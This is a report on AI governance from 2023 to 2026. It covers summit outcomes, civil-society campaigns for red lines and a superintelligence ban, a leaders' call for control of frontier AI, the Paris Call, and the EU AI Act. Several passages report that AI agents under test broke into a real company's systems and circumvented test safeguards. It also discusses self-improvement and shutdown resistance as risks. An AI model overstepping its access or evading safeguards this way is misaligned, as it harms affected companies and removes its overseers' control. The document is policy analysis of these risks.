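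Two groups of advocates saw their work reflected in the result. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, described the promise on languages as "a testament to years of research and advocacy". Partnership on AI said that the emphasis on usage data "reflects the recommendations in our research", though it attributed that emphasis to the declaration, which contains no promise on usage data. Both accounts are plausible, and the advocates had worked on these subjects long before the summit. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for multilingual safety tests, but only four days before the announcement.

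The companies also had commercial reasons to agree, because a model that works well in more languages has more potential customers. Deshmukh and colleagues had noted in January that technology companies were already using figures on uneven adoption to argue for more investment in the Global South. They had also asked whether attention to linguistic diversity would support local alternatives or simply help the dominant products reach more people. The commitments fit the second possibility better, since they mostly require improving and measuring existing products, although four Indian developers also signed them.

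### The research facility and the evaluation network

None of the twelve documents listed in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* of the summit concerns the proposed CERN-like facility. The closest is a Network of AI for Science Institutions, through which existing research bodies would pool their abilities. A voluntary network does not own a large computer or decide who may use it, so the institute's conditions on access and security did not apply. In April, Singh and colleagues suggested that Switzerland could start a discussion about a CERN-like institution to audit AI models, which implies they did not think New Delhi had settled the matter.

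The institute had described the facility as perhaps the summit's most ambitious planned result and said that agreement on it was expected. The institute therefore seems to have known what officials or their advisers were discussing but overestimated how close they were to a decision.

The evaluation network did better. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit to study AI safety and train people in developing countries, according to The Asia Group. This is almost certainly the body that the Future of Life Institute had called the Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation, though the word "safety" was again missing from the name used at the launch. The institute had reported before the summit that the Digital Futures Lab would lead the network and was about to announce it. This evidence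 doesn't show that the institute originated the idea, and the institute didn't claim that it had. It had asked only for a discussion of how the network could help countries evaluate advanced AI themselves.

The network's value will depend on money and access to models. At the summit, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a global AI fund that would aim to raise $3 billion. But neither the declaration nor the companies' commitments included funding for the new evaluators or a right for them to examine models before release.

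### Access without a share in decisions

India opened the summit to the public, set up expert groups and accredited events by outside organisations, some on the main programme. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, credited India with creating more ways for researchers and campaigners from poorer countries to take part. They also thought wider participation across the summit series had helped put equity and sovereignty on the agenda. They work for the Global Network Initiative and a research centre in Delhi, which held an event with more than 400 experts, so they had better access than most.

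Even so, they found little connection between the discussions and the decisions. On the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended, the organisers did not admit civil society. Hickok and colleagues called the general pattern a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to speak on more and more panels but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions.

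They reported no explanation from the organisers for the exclusion. Security may have been one reason, since more than twenty heads of state or government were at the summit. But security would not explain why company executives had a round table with the prime minister that day, while CPPR found no comparable high-level forum for unions, human rights defenders or marginalised communities.

The evidence on cost is thinner. Hickok and colleagues wrote that groups from poorer countries face additional barriers, and that uncertainty about future hosts and agendas makes it hard to budget and plan for taking part. They gave no figures for fares or refused visas. Holding the summit in Delhi must have made attendance much cheaper for Indian groups, but organisations from Africa or Latin America still had to pay for a long journey. Hickok and colleagues warned that participation from poorer countries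 might fall in Geneva unless the organisers made a special effort. They also argued that paying for travel would not be enough, and asked for sessions in which governments, companies and civil society would deliberate together.

### The Future of Life Institute's three submissions compared

By 2026 the institute had written to three very different hosts, and its requests had changed a great deal.

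| Subject | Britain, 2023 | France, 2025 | India, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Seven weeks before the summit | Four days before, after an interim version in November 2024 | One day before |
| Main argument | Catastrophic risk needs a common response | Evidence on loss of control calls for shared standards | Countries need to be able to judge foreign AI themselves |
| Outside testing | Compulsory independent audits before release | Companies commit to independent verification | National audits, and joint demands for tests before release |
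| Licences for large training runs | Yes | No | No |
| International agency | Working group to design one | No | No; conditions for a research facility instead |
| Prohibitions | No release of a model that fails its audit | Five red lines | No legal personhood for AI |
| Frequency of summits | Every six months | Regular intervals | More often than once a year |
| Cooperation across rival blocs | Invite China; talks between China and the United States | A forum that includes China | Safety as a shared commitment among the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia |

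The institute kept asking for outside testing, but by 2026 it wanted the countries that buy AI to do some of the testing themselves and to use access to their markets as leverage to obtain the rest. It made the least progress in getting summits held more often, since the gap between them has grown each time.

The institute's New Delhi submission dropped licences and the international agency without explaining why. The best-documented explanation is that the institute wrote for each host. It used Macron's headings in Paris and said its objectives for New Delhi "align with the three Sutras". Since it adapted its presentation in this way, it probably also left out requests the host would not welcome.

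American opposition is another possible reason the institute asked less of the New Delhi summit. Vance had attacked heavy regulation at the Paris summit, and the United States rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi. This opposition is well documented, but its effect on the institute's drafting is an inference. The institute may also have thought its larger demands were now better pursued elsewhere. Its submission lists the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and two new United Nations bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, but does not give them as a reason for asking less.

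A change of mind is the least likely explanation, because the institute kept campaigning for binding rules elsewhere. In its timeline for the Indian hosts, the institute noted that a United Nations advisory body had called for an international agency to coordinate AI safety, but it did not repeat that call in its own recommendations.

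## From red lines to the leaders' call, September 2025 to December 2026

While India was preparing its summit in the autumn of 2025, campaigners elsewhere published two calls for prohibitions, one timed for the United Nations General Assembly and one addressed to the public. A year later, after AI agents had broken into a real company's systems, the leaders of twenty countries asked for mandatory testing and suggested exploring a new international institution.

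### Two calls for prohibition

The first call, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025), came out on 22 September 2025 and urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people had signed by the launch, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. By July 2026 the organisers listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

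The signatories include people and groups from both sides of the argument over the Bletchley Park summit. Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and PauseAI signed, and so did Connected by Data, which had helped to coordinate the open letter against that summit's focus on remote risks. It was easier for them to agree because the organisers gave only examples of what governments should prohibit and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

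| What people would not be allowed to do with AI | What AI systems would not be allowed to do, or to be |
|---|---|
| Give it authority over nuclear launches | Attack critical infrastructure after an uncontrolled release |
| Deploy weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Help people develop weapons of mass destruction |
| Run social scoring or mass surveillance | Copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission |
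| Pass it off as a human being | Impossible to shut down at once if people lose control of them |
| Produce sexual abuse material or manipulate children | |
| Manipulate large populations with superhuman persuasion | |

Some of these would be much easier to enforce than others. A rule about nuclear launches concerns a few states and their chains of command. Companies already use AI to write software for the next generation of AI, so a rule against systems that "significantly" improve themselves would need a way to measure what counts as significant. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the organisers for leaving the hard part to governments.

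The organisers answered doubts about feasibility by pointing out that rival powers had concluded the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. The Biological Weapons Convention also supports the sceptics' case, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The organisers seem to have recognised this weakness, since they wanted any AI treaty to include auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it.

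They also suggested a timetable. Governments could endorse a first set of red lines in New Delhi in February 2026 and agree a clearer list at a United Nations dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, they could start work on a General Assembly resolution, or a group of willing states could open treaty negotiations. The New Delhi declaration endorsed no red lines. The two later government texts that came closest to the campaign's requests, the leaders' call of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November, contain no list of prohibitions and did not open treaty talks.

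The organisers gave a more positive account of their progress. They reported six workshops in five countries within six months and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They found it significant that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop, but all six are among the campaign's published examples, which many participants had probably read. They also counted Vice-President Vance and Pope Francis among the leaders who had voiced support for binding international guardrails, although Vance had attacked heavy regulation at the Paris summit and Francis had died five months before the campaign began.

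The Future of Life Institute released the second call on 22 October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outsmart humans. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

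AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also named President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and five Nobel laureates. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

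Such a wide coalition is good evidence that worry about superintelligence crosses party lines in the United States. But the statement gives a minister little to put in a bill. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a particular training run will produce superintelligence, so a regulator would have to prohibit something measurable, such as runs above a compute threshold or systems that pass certain tests. The statement proposes no such threshold or test, and it doesn't identify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

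### The United Nations, the G7 and a 72-hour rule

Each summit's host chooses whom to invite, whereas every member state has a seat at the United Nations. In *Governments must act now*, published in March 2026, The Elders, a group of former leaders, called for a more inclusive global dialogue on AI. Its members include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed both of the autumn's calls. The group's urgent concerns included military use of commercial AI, mass surveillance and the electricity and water that data centres consume. The catastrophic risks it raised were biological, chemical and nuclear.

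The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July. Alongside it, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched proposals that were unusually specific for a civil-society document. The group called for testing before release, incident reports within about 72 hours, and a reference range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations.

Both ends of that range appear in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 Safety Standards Policy, as the triggers for its two strictest levels. The range was not necessarily taken from that policy, since Anderljung and colleagues had already used 10²⁶ as their example and researchers often think in powers of ten. The 72 hours also have a precedent in European data-protection law, which gives companies the same time to report a breach of personal data. A government's choice within the range would matter a great deal. The lower figure would cover the run planned by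 Larkfield, the invented developer, which was to use 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 chips over 150 days. Under the upper figure, Larkfield could use more than nine times as many chips for the same time without being covered.

G7 leaders had discussed AI at Évian in France a few weeks earlier. Their talks centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and they adopted a declaration on protecting children online. Political leaders also spoke with the heads of AI companies there on 17 June. Governments had therefore discussed incident sharing, and spoken directly with company heads, before the summer's worst incident.

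In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 September the UN's other new body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first thematic brief. According to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack. The red-lines campaign had hoped the panel would publish a brief setting out which prohibitions scientists could define and verify.

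### What the leaders signed

The same day, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They insisted that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and made three requests:

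1. companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
2. governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

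The first request asks companies to make testing mandatory, but a company can only bind itself, and the leaders did not promise to pass a law. Some newspapers described the statement in stronger terms. The Jakarta Post wrote that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures", and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that the future institution would set binding standards, though the leaders did not use the word "binding". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) was more careful, noting that the statement created no agency, set no thresholds and bound nobody.

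Press reports also disagree about how many countries signed. The Finnish presidency's list of 21 September has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. That leaves 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. The Future of Life Institute counted 22 countries, apparently by counting names. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 a day later, which may include Finland twice or a late signature, since the list remained open.

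The United States, China and Japan were not among the first signatories, and neither were the four governments that had hosted an AI summit (Britain, South Korea, France and India). Switzerland, the next host, had not signed either, but the United Arab Emirates had signed and is to host in 2028. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

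Without the United States and China, the signatories cannot regulate most of the leading developers in their home countries, but they can regulate what those developers sell in their own markets. In February, the Future of Life Institute had urged India to use this leverage. The European Commission already enforces rules on general-purpose models in the European Union. The leaders did not threaten to close their markets to anyone.

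### The call beside the draft of 2023

The Future of Life Institute had asked governments for much of this three years earlier, in its draft declaration for the Bletchley Park summit and the accompanying roadmap.

| Subject | Future of Life Institute, September 2023 | Leaders' call, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Compulsory | "Mandatory", within companies' own protocols |
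| Outside examination | Audits by independent third parties | Independent evaluation, with sufficient access |
| Standards | Common standards, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Common standards; states meet when AI crosses thresholds |
| Incidents | A global database | Shared reporting of serious incidents |
| International institution | A working group to draft a blueprint | States "explore" creating one |
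| Licences for large training runs | Yes | Absent |
| Ban on releasing a model that fails its audit | Yes | Absent |
| Liability | Changes to national law | Absent |
| Monitoring of large computing facilities | Yes | Absent |
| Limits on open release | Above a capability threshold | Absent |

The leaders adopted the parts about finding out what a model can do, but not those about stopping or punishing its developer. If Larkfield's country followed the call fully, outside evaluators would examine the model before release. If the model's ability to break into networks crossed an agreed threshold, the new institution would convene governments. They could then act against Larkfield only under their own laws.

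Even so, this is more than governments accepted at Bletchley Park. But the group of governments is different, and Støre and Stubb could keep stronger language because they did not need American or Chinese agreement.

### Who moved the leaders?

The institute's requests meet the timing test because they came three years before the call, and the institute had asked India for outside testing again in February. But many others had also asked for it, and summit texts and company policies had included outside testing for years.

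The call's wording doesn't give the institute a stronger claim to credit. The most distinctive idea in the call is an institution that convenes states when AI crosses a capability threshold. In 2023 the institute had wanted to use such thresholds differently, to trigger audits and limits on release. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The institute had made that comparison in October 2023, but so had the red-lines organisers and several academic papers.

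Støre, however, told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had acted because of concerns expressed by representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Most summit decisions lack this kind of evidence, in which a named leader explains his own initiative as it is launched. The text of the call is consistent with his account, since the leaders cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" and did not mention campaigners.

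The timing also fits. In mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that development needed to slow until safeguards caught up. He wanted the United States to regulate all its frontier developers, with third-party auditing and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators. The call's request for qualified evaluators with sufficient access is at least as close to the idea of embedded evaluators as to anything the Future of Life Institute wrote in 2023. However, Amodei's essay probably did not start the initiative, because Støre and Stubb would have had very little time to write a text and collect twenty-two names.

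The incidents are the other strong candidate explanation for the leaders' call. The leaders put them near the top of their statement, before the executives' warnings, and the description closely fits the Hugging Face attack. Campaigners had predicted for years that AI systems would escape their tests, but only in 2026 could a head of government cite actual cases. France offers a rough comparison, since President Macron was in office for the Paris summit of February 2025, whose statement contained nothing on loss of control, and at the United Nations in September 2026 he was calling for stronger controls. Campaigners had made their demands throughout that period, but the incidents and the company heads' alarm were new.

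Most likely, the incidents and the executives' warnings persuaded governments to act, and governments then drew on proposals that campaigners, academics and companies had already made. Campaigners may have had some of their influence through the executives, since Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023. A researcher could test this with drafts and correspondence from Oslo and Helsinki, where freedom-of-information laws are fairly broad.

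### The campaigners' reply

The Future of Life Institute responded twice within a week. Anthony Aguirre, now its president, published his statement on 24 September. He welcomed the mood at the United Nations but wanted "practical solutions" in every country:

- licences before a company develops a system and again before it releases it;
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
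- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- exclusion from the market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

The institute's recommendations to France and India did not include licences. They reappear here, seven months after New Delhi, which supports the view that the institute had tailored its summit submissions to the hosts and had not changed its mind.

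On 28 September, Brakel (2026) responded to the leaders' call for the institute in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*. He called the proposals for on-site inspectors and an international institution "excellent first steps" and made three further requests. Countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe, as the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. Countries should also invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement between China and the United States, and they must not give AI companies a "liability shield", a law protecting them from lawsuits.

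The request for hardware addresses a real obstacle. Neither Washington nor Beijing would give the other's inspectors free access to its data centres, so an agreement needs a way to check what chips are doing without exposing the models on them. Research on this could start before any diplomatic breakthrough and without either government's consent. The limit on self-improvement is as hard to define as the red line on it, and Brakel did not explain at what point ordinary help with programming would fall under the limit.

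He also claimed that heads of state had recognised "for the first time" that companies could not manage the risks alone. This overstates how new the call was, because governments at Bletchley Park in 2023 had already recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders tested models.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, was less impressed. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch. He thought governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said the European Union and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European law and the laws against computer intrusion, and by holding developers liable. He argued that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

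AlgorithmWatch and the Future of Life Institute disagree about superintelligence and about who deserves philanthropists' money, but within days of each other both demanded criminal penalties for executives. The Hugging Face attack made it easier for them to agree, because an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers is both a present harm with an identifiable victim and an example of the loss of control that the institute had warned about. Spielkamp's approach is faster, but it works less well for damage no court could put right, which is why the institute also wants companies to need permission beforehand.

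### Washington prefers a promise

Before the call appeared, President Trump vowed on 19 September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, The Jakarta Post reported, and told the General Assembly three days later that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call and repeated its request for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

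American companies showed some independence from their president. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. These requests were close to the first two in the leaders' call. The American government was also willing to talk to China. The day before the call came out, economic officials from the two countries had discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns, and Axios reported on 25 September that their governments had agreed on one for incidents.

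At home, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he announced a one-page accord on superintelligence with senior figures from six companies: Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to maintain "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor. Trump called it "morally binding".

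Nautilus's *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collected criticism of the pledge. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, said the pledge let companies define safety on their own terms and set no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that it did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, pointed out that it omitted the slowdown Amodei had asked for two weeks before. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Three years earlier, participants at Bletchley Park had discussed putting companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course", which was much the same as what the American government was now offering.

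The accord and the leaders' call both provide for outsiders to examine AI companies. Under the accord, the companies largely set the standard themselves, while the leaders wanted governments to coordinate it and perhaps an international institution to verify compliance.

### The Paris Call

France then tried to get governments and companies to agree on a joint text. On 9 November Macron gathered about fifty people in Paris and online, including Altman, Amodei and Bengio. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, and the American treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Far fewer governments signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, listed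 Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. All but France had signed the September call. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also named Japan as a signatory, but Japan may only have attended.

Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted.

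The commitments are more concrete than anything in the September call. Developers would tell the public about the known capabilities, limitations and risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and set up ways to shut them down. Evaluators would look especially at cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, so that outsiders could compare different companies' models. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

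Before the 2025 summit, the Future of Life Institute had asked France for outside verification and attention to loss of control, and got neither. The Paris Call contains both, but the summer's incidents and the executives' change of tone are again a more obvious explanation than the institute's request. The Call still lacks the five red lines the institute had wanted.

Four civil-society organisations signed the Paris Call alongside the governments and companies: LawZero (which Bengio helps to lead), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French institute of international relations). Signing gave them a recognised place in the text, which few groups had had at a summit, though it doesn't show who drafted what. The first three work mainly on AI safety. The published list includes no unions and none of the rights groups that had complained since 2023 of being excluded.

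The Paris Call is not binding either. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". In the call, governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, both to protect those affected and to give companies legal certainty. Clear rules could make it easier for victims to sue, but they could also cap what a company has to pay, which would be a partial version of the shield Brakel feared. The effect will depend on how each country drafts its laws.

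### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland, which will host the next summit, has shown little interest in binding rules. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, mainly wants to promote the country to AI companies. The official theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", is broad enough that the summit could focus on trade promotion or produce an agreement on testing.

Rösti faces pressure at home to be more ambitious. In October 2026, members of all the groups in the Swiss parliament demanded that the summit put extreme risks first. This is harder for him to ignore than a letter from a foreign campaign, because it came from every side of his own parliament, including his own party. The cabinet had set the summit's strategic direction two months earlier, so its response will show whether a host will change course once it has decided. If extreme risks move up the agenda, the members of parliament will have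 a stronger claim to have influenced a summit than anyone who has made a submission so far, unless ministers had already decided on the change because of the summer's incidents.

Civil society started earlier than it did for previous summits, with ICT4Peace delivering its consultation report fourteen months before the Geneva meeting. The Future of Life Institute's usual timing would be too late for this summit. The earliest it has sent a submission to any host is eleven weeks ahead. For Geneva, that would be 5 April 2027, nearly eight months after the cabinet settled the summit's direction.

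The text of the declaration is still open. Governments are to develop the declaration further in 2028 in the United Arab Emirates, which has already signed the leaders' call. Campaigners who want an international institution could therefore ask the Swiss for something modest, such as a mandate to study one and report to the 2028 summit, similar to the working group that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

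## How similar proposals fared in legislation and public consultations

Lawmakers usually publish their drafts, which summit negotiators rarely do, and their amendments and votes have dates, so anyone can check whether an idea entered a bill before or after a campaign group proposed it. Proposals are also harder to get into a law than into a summit declaration, because companies have to obey the law and will contest its wording.

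The Future of Life Institute's boldest claim of influence was about the European Union's AI Act. In its final recommendations for the Paris summit, the institute wrote that the Act regulated general-purpose AI "thanks in large part to the advocacy of FLI" and other civil-society partners. General-purpose AI means systems that can do many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots, and includes what the British government called frontier AI.

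### How general-purpose AI entered the European AI Act

In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the member states' governments (in the Council) and the European Parliament each amend it. The three then negotiate a final text. The country that holds the Council presidency, which rotates every six months, writes the compromise drafts.

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. It would have imposed safety requirements on AI systems that posed a high risk of harm, according to Boine and Rolnick (2023) in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*. Whether a system counted as high-risk depended mainly on its intended purpose. This test suited software that ranks job applicants, but was hard to apply to a large language model, which has no single purpose.

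The Future of Life Institute asked for an assessment of all of a system's intended uses as early as 4 August 2021, in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*. The paper's main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that tended to associate Muslims with violence.

The first draft to mention general-purpose AI would have excluded such systems from the law unless someone used them in a high-risk application, the opposite of what the institute wanted. The Slovenian presidency proposed this on 29 November 2021, as Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records. A contributor to *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the new article a "double-edged sword". It weakened the law but also created a legal category to which lawmakers could later attach duties.

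The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) proposed how to fill that category. It illustrates the problem with two image-recognition systems, one that finds signs of skin cancer and one that finds potholes. Each has one intended purpose, but a system that could do both would have two, and a general-purpose system might have hundreds, many of them unforeseen. If the law ignored the original developer, every small company that built a product on the system would have to make it comply, perhaps without knowing how it worked. The institute borrowed much of this argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. The paper barely mentioned catastrophe and stressed that most of the developers were American or Chinese, while the companies left to handle compliance were European.

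The paper defines general-purpose AI as systems that perform "generally applicable functions such as image/speech recognition, audio/video generation, pattern detection", followed by question answering and translation. The Slovenian draft had used the same list in the same order six months earlier. The institute copied the governments' definition but reversed its purpose, so finding that list in a later draft would not be evidence of the institute's influence.

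Governments changed course that same month. On 17 May they discussed a French text that set requirements for general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The institute's paper was probably written before that text circulated, because it describes the French presidency as still reviewing comments. But according to the paper, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of the paper's first recommendation. In March the Ada Lovelace Institute had also published an opinion by the lawyer Lilian Edwards criticising the Slovenian approach, according to Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022).

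Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that the Council's position of late 2022 applied some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems but left the difficult details to the Commission. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, a week before governments finalised that position. ChatGPT therefore can't explain why governments first decided to regulate these systems, which is the best evidence for the campaigners' claim.

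ChatGPT's popularity helps to explain why the final rules were so much more detailed. It surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's principal drafter, told a Swiss newspaper that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fed apocalyptic scenarios. Silicon Continent, which considers the Act bad law, cites the Future of Life Institute's pause letter as part of that atmosphere, though it is unclear whether Mazzini also mentioned the letter. Even the institute's account, in Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, accepts that ChatGPT made the gap in the law "politically impossible to ignore".

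### What the companies won back

Companies began lobbying against these rules before ChatGPT's release. In September 2022, business associations, including the software industry's BSA, objected to a Czech compromise that would have brought general-purpose AI into the Act. A civil-society coalition published a letter on the subject on 25 October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022* (2022).

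European Parliament committees approved their version of the AI Act in May 2023. The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Jones, 2023) welcomed it as "in line with our 2021 position paper". The AI Now Institute and other researchers had also pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, in a brief with more than 50 signatories (*GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*).

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet commissioners and heads of state after the full Parliament voted in June. The group dated the companies' large-scale offensive from that vote, although its earlier report, *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), had already described a "fierce Big Tech lobbying offensive" in February 2023. European developers also lobbied,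 including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. In a Council of the EU note late in 2023, the presidency asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, and the final Act contains a partial one.

The Future of Life Institute was still asking for outside assessments in July 2023, in its recommendations for the final negotiations (Future of Life Institute (2023)). Its May 2022 proposals can be compared with the law that took effect in August 2024.

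| The institute's request, May 2022 | The AI Act |
|---|---|
| Regulate general-purpose AI by default | Yes, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Developers assess foreseeable misuse and new risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Developers inform the companies that use their systems | Yes, with exceptions for open-source models |
| Developers register their systems in an EU database | Developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
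| An outside body takes part in an assessment before release | No; developers evaluate their own models |

The institute got the scope it wanted but not the independent check, which would have restricted companies most. The May 2022 paper did not propose one of the Act's most distinctive features, a higher tier that begins at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. That tier is closer to a request by another group, RCG, which wanted compute thresholds to identify "frontier models" and cited Anderljung and colleagues.

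The institute's claim is much stronger than any it could make about a summit. Its 2021 paper came before any draft mentioned general-purpose AI, and it kept sending lawmakers usable legal text for two years. But several other groups made the same case, at least one member of Parliament supported it early, and no official is on record giving the institute the main credit. "In large part" may be true of the civil-society groups together, but the drafts cannot show how much was due to the institute.

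### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts, whom Yoshua Bengio helped to lead, wrote the code over several drafts, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which drew on interviews with insiders, says the process favoured large companies. It reports that in early 2025 Meta attacked the second draft and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. The experts then missed their 17 February deadline for the third draft. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute blamed industry pressure and said the hardest dispute was over rules for the 10 to 15 largest models (PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*). Uuk was a participant with a stake in the outcome, and the delay may have had other causes.

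Under the code, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models are still expected to write a safety framework, set levels of risk at which they will act, and in most cases let independent evaluators test the model. The institute had urged the EU to build the Seoul commitments into the code, and in substance the experts did. However, their first draft, from mid-November 2024, already required a safety framework twelve days before the institute published its first set of recommendations for Paris.

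Rights groups concerned with present harm did worse than groups that feared catastrophe, whose main concerns stayed in the code. Early drafts required every developer of an advanced model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, one of the rights groups' main concerns, but the third draft made this optional. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

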